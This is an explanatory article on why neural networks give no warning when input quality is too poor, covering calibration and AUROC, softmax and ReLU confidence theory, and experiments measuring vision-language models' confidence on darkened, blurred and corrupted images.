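# Why deep learning systems do not signal the input quality they need, and how to measure their limits by experiment

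## The claim and its basic terms

A deep learning system is a computer program built around a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the answers supplied with the examples. These systems label photographs, transcribe speech, read medical scans and help steer cars.

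Input quality means the measurable properties of an input, such as sharpness, brightness, noise or completeness, that affect how well a deep learning model does its task. Conventional software often rejects bad input. For example, a program that expects a date and receives a name stops with an error message. But machine learning systems "tend to fail silently", as *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) puts it, and the people who run them rarely inspect the incoming data for signs of change.

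### A dark photograph

Qwen2-VL-2B is a small, openly available model that takes an image and a question and returns text. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested it on 100 photographs of food. For each photograph, the model had to pick the name of the dish from four options and state its confidence from 0 to 100. It picked correctly on 99% of the clear photographs. Ferdous then cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. Accuracy fell to 22%, a little under the 25% expected from random guessing, but the average stated confidence was 87%. Across all 19 conditions, including the clear photographs, average confidence stayed between 87% and 90%.

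The exact size of the drop is uncertain. A follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), tested the same model on 100 food photographs darkened by the same factor, and the model scored 60%. Sampling variation does not explain the gap from the earlier figure, which had a 95% interval of 14% to 30%. The follow-up used a newly chosen prompt and made sure to credit one-word replies, and either change may explain part of the gap. A larger model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, scored 80% on the dark photographs. All of these figures are well below the models' scores on clear photographs.

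Compare a laboratory balance. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a "rated operating condition" as one that must hold during measurement for an instrument to perform as designed. Such conditions usually take the form of intervals, both for the quantity being measured and for anything else that influences the reading. A balance's data sheet might give 0 to 200 grams for the load and 10 to 30 °C for the room. The weights of Qwen2-VL-2B include no such line for brightness. (The balance may well show a wrong weight at 45 °C without any warning. But its owner can look up the limit.)

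### Three statements in one

The claim that deep learning systems do not signal the input quality they need is really three statements:

1. A trained network contains no stated input requirement.
2. It raises no reliable alarm when an input falls short of the requirement.
3. Developers therefore have to find the requirement by experiment.

Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others. A network with no stated requirement for input quality might still withhold its answer whenever a picture is too dark, in which case few users would need a data sheet. A developer might also publish an excellent data sheet for a network that answers with full confidence on dark pictures.

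A trained network contains no statement of the input quality it needs. The software around it enforces a format, so an image with the wrong dimensions causes an error. But the software accepts an entirely black image with the right dimensions, because it is still a valid grid of numbers. Developers can document quality requirements, but they have to get the figures from somewhere other than the network's weights.

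Whether an alarm exists depends on the model, the signal and the kind of damage. In the follow-up study, Ferdous also recorded internal confidence, the average probability that the network assigned to the words of its answer, and set a threshold for each model so that it would answer 90% of the clear photographs. The larger model then answered only 39% of the darkest photographs, all correctly, so its confidence worked as an alarm. The small model, compressed to save memory, did worse. Under strong glare, it gave confident wrong answers to 12% of all inputs.

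In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an evaluation of how Tesla's driving software detects and responds to reduced visibility on the road. It has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Its letter to Tesla, a request for information, describes a "potential" failure to detect such conditions and alert the driver in time to respond.

An older test illustrates why inspecting a network is not enough to find its limits. Swingler, in *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (2022), darkened 590 photographs step by step and recorded when three well-known image networks, all trained on ImageNet, fell to 50% accuracy. The photographs began at an average brightness of 151, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). EfficientNetB0 fell to 50% at a brightness of 31, ResNet50 at 18 and Inception V3 at 8.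 The order changed when random colours replaced some of the pixels. ResNet50 fell to 50% with 8% of the pixels replaced, and EfficientNetB0 with 16%. Current models will have other limits, but a buyer could not have worked out these figures from the three networks' designs or shared training data.

A model's working range is the set of input conditions under which it meets a stated level of performance. With 50% accuracy as the stated level, ResNet50's working range for darkness ended at 18, and it would have ended sooner with a stricter level.

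### The word "silent"

Machine learning researchers call a wrong output a silent failure when no error, refusal or drop in confidence marks it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains that these failures do damage because deployed vision systems automatically accept predictions above some confidence level, including wrong ones.

Engineers of dependable computers use the word "silent" for nearly the opposite. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004), which sets out the field's standard vocabulary, defines a silent failure as one in which a system delivers no service at all. A fail-silent system is built so that its failures are, to an acceptable extent, of this kind. Designers want this property because when a faulty sensor stops transmitting, the rest of the machine can detect the missing message and switch to a spare. A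 neural network given a dark photograph still produces an output, so there is no missing message to detect.

In the older vocabulary, a content failure is one in which the delivered information is wrong, and an unsignaled failure is one that comes without a warning. The network's wrong answer on the dark photograph is therefore an unsignaled content failure. Avizienis et al. add that a warning mechanism can itself go wrong, by missing a failure or by reporting one that has not happened. Both errors matter for any alarm that a developer adds to a network, because an alarm that sounds on every photograph misses no failures but is useless.

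### What goes in and what comes out

A typical image classifier takes a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. It returns one score for each possible class. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The standard softmax formula raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These values are positive and add up to 1, as they would for any picture. The answer is "cat", and the usual measure of confidence is the largest value, here 0.67. Shin and Kim call this measure the canonical baseline for predicting failures.

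Models that produce text have two kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is the number a model outputs when a user asks for one, as Ferdous did. Internal confidence is the average of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it generated the answer, which someone with access to the model's workings can read. An answer with two tokens of probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 has an internal confidence of 0.8. In the first of the two food experiments, internal confidence fell by less than 0.06 on the darkest photographs while accuracy fell by 0.77.

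These calculations do not measure how closely the input resembles the training examples. Confidence can stay high on input very unlike those examples because, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains, the network performs the same operation on it as on familiar input.

### Two ways for inputs to change

The training distribution describes which kinds of input the training data represent and how often each kind occurs. If 9,900 of 10,000 training photographs show daylight scenes, 100 show dusk and none show night, the distribution is 99% daylight and 1% dusk. An input drawn from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD).

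Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer unchanged. If the network above is used in a camera that takes 60% of its pictures at night, the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat". In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), the distribution of inputs P(X) differs between training and use, while P(Y|X), the distribution of correct answers given the input, stays the same. Blur, noise and poor light usually count as covariate shift. For medical scans, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists image quality, angle of view and scanning protocol as things that can vary without changing the correct label.

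Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs for which none of its possible answers is right. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle category. If 5 of every 100 pictures sent to the cat, dog and horse network show bicycles, its accuracy cannot exceed 95%, however sharp the pictures are. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the model should make no prediction for such inputs.

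### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct at that confidence. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence, of which 80 should be correct.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns this into a single number. The recipe in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

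$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.90, and 48 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 are right, so their accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE weights each gap by its group's share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

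AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. When the score is a model's confidence and the groups are its right and wrong answers, AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Researchers also compute AUROC for other pairs of groups, such as familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a high value for one pair does not imply a high value for another.

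Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every prediction and is right 90 times in 100. All its predictions fall into one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which ten answers to discard. If dimmer lighting cut accuracy to 22% and the model still assigned 0.90, the ECE would rise to 0.68, but computing it would require the correct answers.

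Real models come close to this. In Ferdous's follow-up, the uncompressed small model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an average AUROC of 0.56. Its internal confidence had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a far better AUROC, 0.95. Anyone choosing between the two by calibration error would have picked the stated confidence, even though its AUROC was barely better than chance. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

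*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives a small example in which calibration error rises sharply when a predictor improves slightly. In a medical version of the example, a predictor gives two patients, one healthy and one ill, a 50% chance of illness each. Half of the patients at 50% are ill, so the calibration error is zero. If the predictor instead gives the healthy patient 49% and the ill one 51%, it ranks them correctly, but its calibration error rises to 0.49, because nobody at 49% is ill and everybody at 51% is. If the predictions are binned, the error depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number of equal bins puts both patients in the middle bin, which gives an error of zero, while an even number separates them and gives 0.49 again.

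AUROC is itself unreliable when a model makes few errors. In Ferdous's first experiment, the small model was wrong on about one in a hundred clear photographs, so the AUROC of 0.92 for its internal confidence rests on roughly one mistake. On the darkest photographs it made nearly eighty mistakes, and the AUROC was 0.62. The interval, 0.48 to 0.75, includes 0.5, so the confidence may have been no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

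### Poor input and unfamiliar input

"Too poor" and "unlike the training data" are different conditions, though they often occur together. A blurred image may resemble the training data and still contain too little information for the task, while an unusual image may be easy for the system to handle.

Suppose a traffic camera's network was trained on a year of the camera's own footage, including thousands of frames in which headlights smear the number plate into a white bar. Another such frame would be familiar but unreadable, and a test for unfamiliarity would accept it. The reverse case is an unfamiliar image that a network can still use. When Swingler removed all colour from the photographs, all three networks kept an accuracy of around 80%, but two to five passes of a simple blur were enough to halve their accuracy.

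This difference affects tools built to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors of unknown classes rely so heavily on covariate shift that they easily mistake altered pictures of known classes for unknown ones. The model might have handled many of those pictures. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that the distributions of whole data streams shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. Shin and Kim report that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse than plain softmax confidence at catching wrong answers.

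"Poor" must also be defined relative to a model. If a photograph of a dish is completely black, the dish still has a correct label, but no network could recover it from the pixels. In less extreme cases, the information may survive while a particular network fails to use it. At an average brightness of 15, Swingler's ResNet50 was already below 50% accuracy on the same photographs for which Inception V3 was still above it, so measuring brightness alone would not have revealed the difference.

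## Why a network answers every input it is given

Suppose someone photographs a cat in a dim room and sends the picture to the cat, dog and horse network described above. The network turns the file into three scores using ordinary arithmetic, and no step depends on whether the cat is still recognisable.

### From a poor photograph to valid numbers

The software first resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, because the network accepts only that size. (Swingler also resized the test photographs before degrading them.) If the file is a 56 by 56 thumbnail, the software fills in the missing pixels by blending their neighbours. The resized picture contains the usual 150,528 numbers, sixteen for each number in the thumbnail, and no record of the original size.

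Next, normalisation shifts and rescales the pixel values to a range that suits training, for example by dividing each by 255, subtracting 0.45 and dividing by 0.25. Black becomes −1.8 and full brightness becomes 2.2. A patch of pale fur with a value of 204 in good light becomes 1.4. At 15% of that brightness, its value is 31, which becomes −1.31. Shadows in well-lit photographs produce the same number, so it is not unusual. But the darkness has destroyed information, because fur values of 204 and 206 both round to 31 and no later step can separate them.

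Papernot and Frosst (2019) observe in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that developers deploy models with little input validation. In effect, those developers expect a correct answer for anything the input layer can represent.

The numbers then pass through the network's layers, which are made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. For example, a ReLU unit might respond to edges by computing 2 × (left pixel − right pixel) − 0.3. At the edge of a sharp whisker, with pixels of 0.8 and 0.2, it outputs 0.9. Blur might bring the pixels to 0.55 and 0.45, so the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. A plain wall, with both pixels at 0.5, also gives 0. Later layers therefore receive the same number from this unit for the blurred whisker as for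 the wall, and they process that zero as an ordinary value, not as a sign that something is missing.

### No option for "cannot tell"

In a network that classifies pictures as cat, dog or horse, softmax always divides a total of 1 among the three classes, whatever the picture shows. If all three scores (logits) are zero, each class gets one third, and many libraries break the tie by returning the first class in the list. A completely black photograph could therefore be labelled "cat" because the classes are listed alphabetically.

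The formula also discards the overall level of the scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three values as the earlier 2, 1 and 0, because only the differences between scores affect the result. An input with strong evidence for one class and an input with hardly any evidence for any class can therefore have the same confidence. Low confidence is also ambiguous, since an even split between cat and dog could come from a sharp picture of both animals or from a picture too dark to classify.

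A developer could add a fourth output for "cannot tell", but the network would still need training that gives this output a use.

### What training leaves out

Most classifiers learn by minimising a quantity known as cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *p* is the softmax value for the correct class *y* on input *x*. An example adds 0.40 to the sum if *p* is 0.67, but only 0.05 if *p* is 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average.

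The training loss is a sum over training examples. If a blurred copy of a picture is not in the training set, the network could return any answer on it without raising the loss. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) states more generally that training does not necessarily constrain the output outside the training domain.

The loss doesn't measure how sharp an image the learned features need, either. Suppose fur texture alone or body outline alone is enough to tell cats from dogs in a set of sharp photographs. One network might rely on texture and another on outline, and both could have the same loss. A little blur wipes out the texture but leaves the outline, so the first network needs much sharper pictures than the second, a difference that accuracy on sharp photographs would not reveal.

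Researchers can produce such pairs on purpose. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. It concludes that, without further assumptions, tests on familiar data cannot reliably pick out the model that will do best on unfamiliar data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states the stronger proposition that no test inside the training distribution can separate the candidate functions when noise dominates.

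Training sets often worsen the problem. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often prefer high-quality training data, although real inputs frequently contain noise and other distortions. The paper investigates adding controlled noise to the training images. This can extend a network's working range, but the loss is still a single average over clean and noisy examples, so it does not identify the noise level at which accuracy becomes too low for the job.

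### Confidence far from the data

This matters largely because a network's confidence does not automatically fall on strange inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, confidence rises once the input is far enough from that data.

The family consists of networks built from ReLU units and other piecewise linear parts. A ReLU unit is linear except for one bend at zero, so a network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

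Now take an input *x* and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. The input moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it. There are finitely many of them, so the line must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class *k* is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

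where $v_k$ holds that region's weights for the class and $a_k$ is a constant. As α grows, the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from the others without limit, and its softmax value approaches 1.

With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where *g* is the gap between the logits. A gap of 2 gives 0.88. If the constants are equal, an input five times as large in the same direction has a gap of 10, which gives 0.99995, although the larger input contains no more evidence about the class. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every logit by a fixed number, only moves the problem to larger inputs. Dividing by 5 lowers the confidence to 0.88 again, but an input twenty-five times the original size raises it back to 0.99995.

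The theorem requires that the network be piecewise linear, that inputs be free to grow without limit, and that no two classes have identical weights in the same region. Hein and colleagues consider the last condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The result holds in almost every direction, with exceptions where two classes tie for the fastest-growing score. It does not extend to all classifiers. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored points, give all classes nearly equal values when the input is far from the data.

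They tried the construction on real networks by scaling up images of random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several more elaborate measures of uncertainty also settle at fixed values far from the data, including some that combine multiple ReLU networks.

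Many language models replace ReLU with a smooth function, GELU. *Exactness at Inference* reports a small GELU network that learned to square numbers between −3 and 3. Given 200, it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000, because far from the data its output grows along a straight line, much as a ReLU network's does. But language models usually also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a standard spread. Ziomek and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such step keeps the average output bounded, however distant the input. In their experiments with small networks, the outputs levelled off too. Confidence can still be high when outputs are bounded. If the gap between two classes' scores levels off at 10, the confidence is 0.99995.

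### Why blur and darkness are a different case

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up forever, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Blur keeps pixel values within their original range because it replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours.

Darkening a picture reverses the argument. In a ReLU network with no biases and no normalisation, cutting the brightness to 15% would reduce a gap of 2 to 0.3, and the confidence from 0.88 to 0.57. But real networks have biases, and normalisation turns black into −1.8 instead of zero. As a picture darkens, it therefore approaches the normalised all-black image, and the theorem doesn't determine the confidence there.

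Networks can be highly confident on meaningless inputs even when every value is within the valid range. Hein and colleagues also clipped their scaled-up noise back to that range, and each normally trained network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. When the noise is scaled by a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with darker specks. This is an extreme case, but severely overexposed images also have many values at the maximum.

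*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) argues that the scaling example is misleading for more ordinary images. A network's filters produce their largest outputs when a patch of the image matches their weights. Unfamiliar images rarely match well, so the activations (the numbers the units pass on) tend to be smaller by the final layer. Smaller activations produce smaller gaps between the logits. If the activations halve, a gap of 2 becomes 1 and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

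Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much two causes contribute when confidence fails to identify unfamiliar input. They trained a standard image network on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar input. Confidence separated the familiar from the unfamiliar with an average AUROC of 0.884, which is 0.116 short of a perfect score. They attributed 0.042 of that shortfall mainly to unfamiliar inputs that land in regions of high confidence, the kind of failure the theorem describes. They attributed the other 0.074 to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce the same final activations, as the whisker and the wall did in a single unit. The split depends on how well their statistical model fits the activations, and they tested whole unrelated datasets, not blurred photographs. Still, it suggests that overlap accounts for more of the problem with images than runaway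 confidence does.

A face recognition network's activations can contain information about image quality. *AdaFace* (2022) reports that the overall size of the final activations correlates with the quality of the image. In *MagFace* (2021), which trains a network so that this size reflects how recognisable a face is, values around 28 mostly belonged to faces in profile and values around 35 to high-quality frontal ones. A developer could set a threshold on this size to filter out poor images, but would have to extract it from the network, because softmax does not output it separately. The size isn't always a reliable guide to quality. *FunFace* (2026) compared it in AdaFace with three measures of how useful a face image is for recognition. Size rose with usefulness among low-scoring images, but fell as usefulness rose among high-scoring ones.

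### Drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' outputs tend to move closer to one constant value as the test data becomes less like the training data, which seems to contradict the theorem. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered data, including corrupted photographs and blurred faces. They measured how much each test set differed from the training data by how easily a simple classifier could be trained to tell the two apart.

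That constant is roughly the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class in the training labels. If 60% of the training pictures show cats, 30% dogs and 10% horses, the outputs drift toward 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to shrinking activations. As they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the activations in the later layers became weaker because they lined up less well with the directions the weights respond to. The biases do not depend on the input, so they made up a growing part of the output. The researchers calculated that, with no incoming signal, the last layers would return an output close to the best constant guess.

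The two findings can both be true. *Exactness at Inference* explains that softmax values cannot exceed 1 and that normalisation layers limit activations, while a network that predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs has neither limit. The paper describes the drift as more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. For example, a network that estimates age from a badly blurred face may return something near the average age in its training data. Some of Kang and colleagues' networks also returned a margin of error that tended to widen as inputs grew stranger, so users who check the margin do get a signal.

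For a classifier, the drift usually lowers confidence, but the network still outputs a class and may do so with high confidence. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, the best constant guess is "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95. A network that follows the pattern would drift toward that answer as the scans became unreadable.

Kang and colleagues trained networks with a different goal, which was to predict a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing blindly earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best choice if the response must be the same for every input. As the test data became less like the training data, these networks abstained more often, while standard classifiers almost never did. Under the same rewards, a user of a standard classifier could reject every answer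 with a confidence below 0.8, the point where the expected reward is zero. This works only if confidence is still well calibrated on the poor inputs. To calibrate it for their own benchmark of ideal abstention, the researchers used labelled examples of the altered data.

The drift has exceptions. The age-estimating networks followed the pattern when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces. But when the researchers added impulse noise, which scatters extreme values over the picture, the estimated ages rose, moving away from the constant. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

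### Graceful degradation

A system degrades gracefully if damage or poor input reduces its performance gradually instead of stopping it. Researchers have long considered this a strength of neural networks. Each output depends on many weights and inputs, so corrupting a few of them usually changes the output only a little.

Part of the reason is mathematical. *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the blog of the software library Keras, describes a network as a chain of simple, continuous transformations. The post's predictions about what such networks would never do have aged badly, but this description is sound. The output of a continuous function can change steeply but never jumps, so the network's scores have no break at the edge of its working range.

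In Swingler's tests, averaged over 14 kinds of degradation, both accuracy and the probability given to the correct label fell steadily over 30 levels of severity.

As a single photograph darkens, the label changes abruptly when the score for "dog" overtakes the score for "cat". But "dog" is as valid an output as "cat", and a user who has only the dark photograph has no earlier answer to compare it with. A class name shows no sign of poor input, unlike an analogue television picture, which also degraded gracefully but had visible snow.

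Even a developer with labelled test images can miss the point at which a network stops being accurate enough. Suppose a job needs 85% accuracy, and a network scores 93%, 90%, 87%, 84% and 80% at five successive levels of blur. Accuracy falls below 85% between the third and fourth levels, but the drop there is three points, the same as at each of the two steps before. With 100 test images per level, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so chance alone could hide the drop below 85%. The limit also depends on the job, since the same network would still be accurate enough at the fifth level if the job needed only 80%.

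## What a vision model's confidence does as the image gets worse

When researchers damaged labeled images and measured accuracy and confidence together, confidence fell by less than accuracy in most of the results, and in some it hardly changed. Experiments are needed because theory alone does not predict how confidence behaves on a damaged photograph. Weaker activations tend to lower it, but a network can also be highly confident on an image that contains no recognizable object.

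### Image classifiers lose some confidence

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, compared visible damage with unfamiliar content. They trained ResNet-50 to sort pictures into broad categories such as dog, bear and big cat. Some of the test pictures were undamaged but showed subtypes missing from the training set, such as new kinds of big cat, for which the right answer was still "big cat". They also took test pictures of familiar subtypes and applied 15 standard corruptions, including noise and blur, at five levels of severity.

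A corruption that causes more errors usually lowers confidence more too, so Su and colleagues compared corruptions with unseen subtypes at equal accuracy loss. For example, if unseen subtypes reduce accuracy by 30 points, and blur reduces it by 25 points at one level and 35 at the next, the confidence to use for blur is halfway between its values at those two levels. They averaged the result over every corruption they could match this way.

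Across four datasets, corruption lowered average confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. On the largest dataset, the network started with 91% accuracy and 93% average confidence. Each change cut accuracy to about 61%, while average confidence fell to about 75% on the corrupted pictures and 82% on the unseen subtypes.

A classifier's confidence does fall when images are visibly damaged. An operator with no correct answers to check against could still notice average confidence falling from 93% to 75% and suspect a problem. But confidence fell by only about six points for every ten points of accuracy lost, and anyone who read 75% confidence as 75% accuracy would overestimate accuracy by 14 points. The average also doesn't show which images the operator should distrust.

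The experiment used one architecture, trained from scratch. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, confidence fell by 5.6 points for every ten points of accuracy lost to corruption and by 5.2 for every ten lost on unseen subtypes, so the difference between the two conditions nearly disappeared. In both networks, confidence fell less than accuracy when images were visibly damaged.

The study's largest calibration error came from undamaged pictures, which a check on sharpness or brightness would have passed. The network trained from scratch was right on 96% of familiar big cats but only 5% of unseen ones, where its calibration error was 81 points.

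### Stated confidence hardly moves

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text, so a user can ask them how sure they are. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked this of three commercial models that are now several generations old: GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They damaged the images with noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five levels. The questions were open-ended and the researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand, so they used small sets of 36 images with easy questions, 29 with hard ones and 13 with counting tasks.

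On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, and stated confidence stayed fairly stable. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly answered that it had a tag on its ear, with 95% confidence. After the researchers added a little noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On the hard questions, accuracy was lower, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened for all three kinds of damage.

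Stated confidence did sometimes fall. As one photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became blurrier, Claude 3 Opus's confidence declined but never went below 60%, even when it eventually placed the bridge at Lake Como in Italy.

The models also sometimes refused to answer at higher severities. On the easy questions with defocus blur, GPT-4V refused much more often than the other two models and was the best calibrated of the three. All three rarely refused JPEG-compressed images. A refusal is a useful signal because a user can't mistake it for an answer, although its cause may be unclear. Gemini's safety filter blocked eight images in the easy and hard sets, probably because it misclassified heavy distortion as explicit content. The researchers counted refusals as neither right nor wrong, so each model's accuracy figures cover only the questions it answered.

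### Internal confidence works until the damage is severe

The companies behind those three models did not give the researchers access to token probabilities. Ferdous used two small open models partly to get these probabilities and compare stated with internal confidence on the same answers. Each model answered 100 food questions under each of 19 conditions: clear photographs, and six kinds of damage at three levels each.

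Five of the six kinds of image degradation did little harm to Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy, which stayed at 87% or higher. But with darkening, which also added noise at each level, accuracy fell from 99% at half brightness to 92% at 30% brightness and 22% at 15%. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Damage | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
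|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking to 15%, then enlarging | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Darkening to 30% | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Darkening to 15% | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

With 100 photographs per condition, an accuracy of 0.92 means eight mistakes. Eight is few for estimating an AUROC, though much better than the single mistake behind the figure for clear photographs. For motion blur, shrinking and darkening to 30%, the 95% intervals for stated and internal confidence do not overlap. After shrinking, for example, the interval was 0.30 to 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.88 to 1.00 for internal confidence. The intervals overlap for glare and JPEG compression, so the advantage of internal confidence is less certain there.

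At 15% brightness, internal confidence lost its advantage, and stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC. Both signals were only slightly lower on average than on clear photographs, stated confidence by 0.029 and internal confidence by 0.057.

SmolVLM, the other small model, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Its accuracy was 97% on clear photographs and 42% on the darkest ones. The AUROC of its internal confidence was above 0.5 in all 19 conditions, but several intervals contained 0.5, including the one for the darkest photographs (0.42 to 0.66). Ferdous mostly could not collect its stated confidence. He tried three prompts on five photographs each, and the best prompt produced a readable number only once.

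Ferdous also tried to correct Qwen2-VL-2B's confidence with temperature scaling, fitted on clear photographs. The model was right on nearly all of these but usually gave a confidence of 0.90, so it was slightly underconfident, and the fitted correction raised its confidence. The standard formula turns 0.90 into 0.988, which fits the reported fall in calibration error on clear photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. It also turns 0.87, the average confidence on the darkest photographs, into 0.978, and the calibration error there rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous's explanation is that rescaling a nearly constant number can't add information. Because the correction was fitted on clear photographs, it also raised confidence on dark ones, where confidence was already too high.

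These results come from food photographs with artificial damage. Ferdous asked each model for its confidence with only one prompt, and warns that the prompt may partly explain why Qwen2-VL-2B so often stated 0.90. The multiple-choice format also did not allow refusals, a signal that sometimes appeared in the commercial models.

### A wrong answer can look much like a right one

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tracked how answers to individual questions changed as the image got worse. They gave 13 open models 849 multiple-choice questions, showing each image uncorrupted and with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For every question, they recorded how the model divided its probability among the options.

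The measure of uncertainty is normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same amount. When an answer was right on the original image and stayed right after corruption, normalised entropy rose by 0.029 on average. When a right answer turned wrong, it rose by 0.106, which is a larger rise but still a small one. In a question with four options, normalised entropy rises by roughly that much when the leading option's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.85 and the other three share the rest equally. An operator would also struggle to detect such a rise, because it is measured against the original image, and a deployed camera provides only the damaged one.

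Another of their measures is the gap between confidence and correctness. A right answer given a probability of 0.9 has a gap of 0.1, and a wrong answer given the same probability has a gap of 0.9. For answers that became wrong, the gap grew by 0.679 on average. Since the gap can't start below zero, the models must have given these wrong answers an average probability of at least 0.679.

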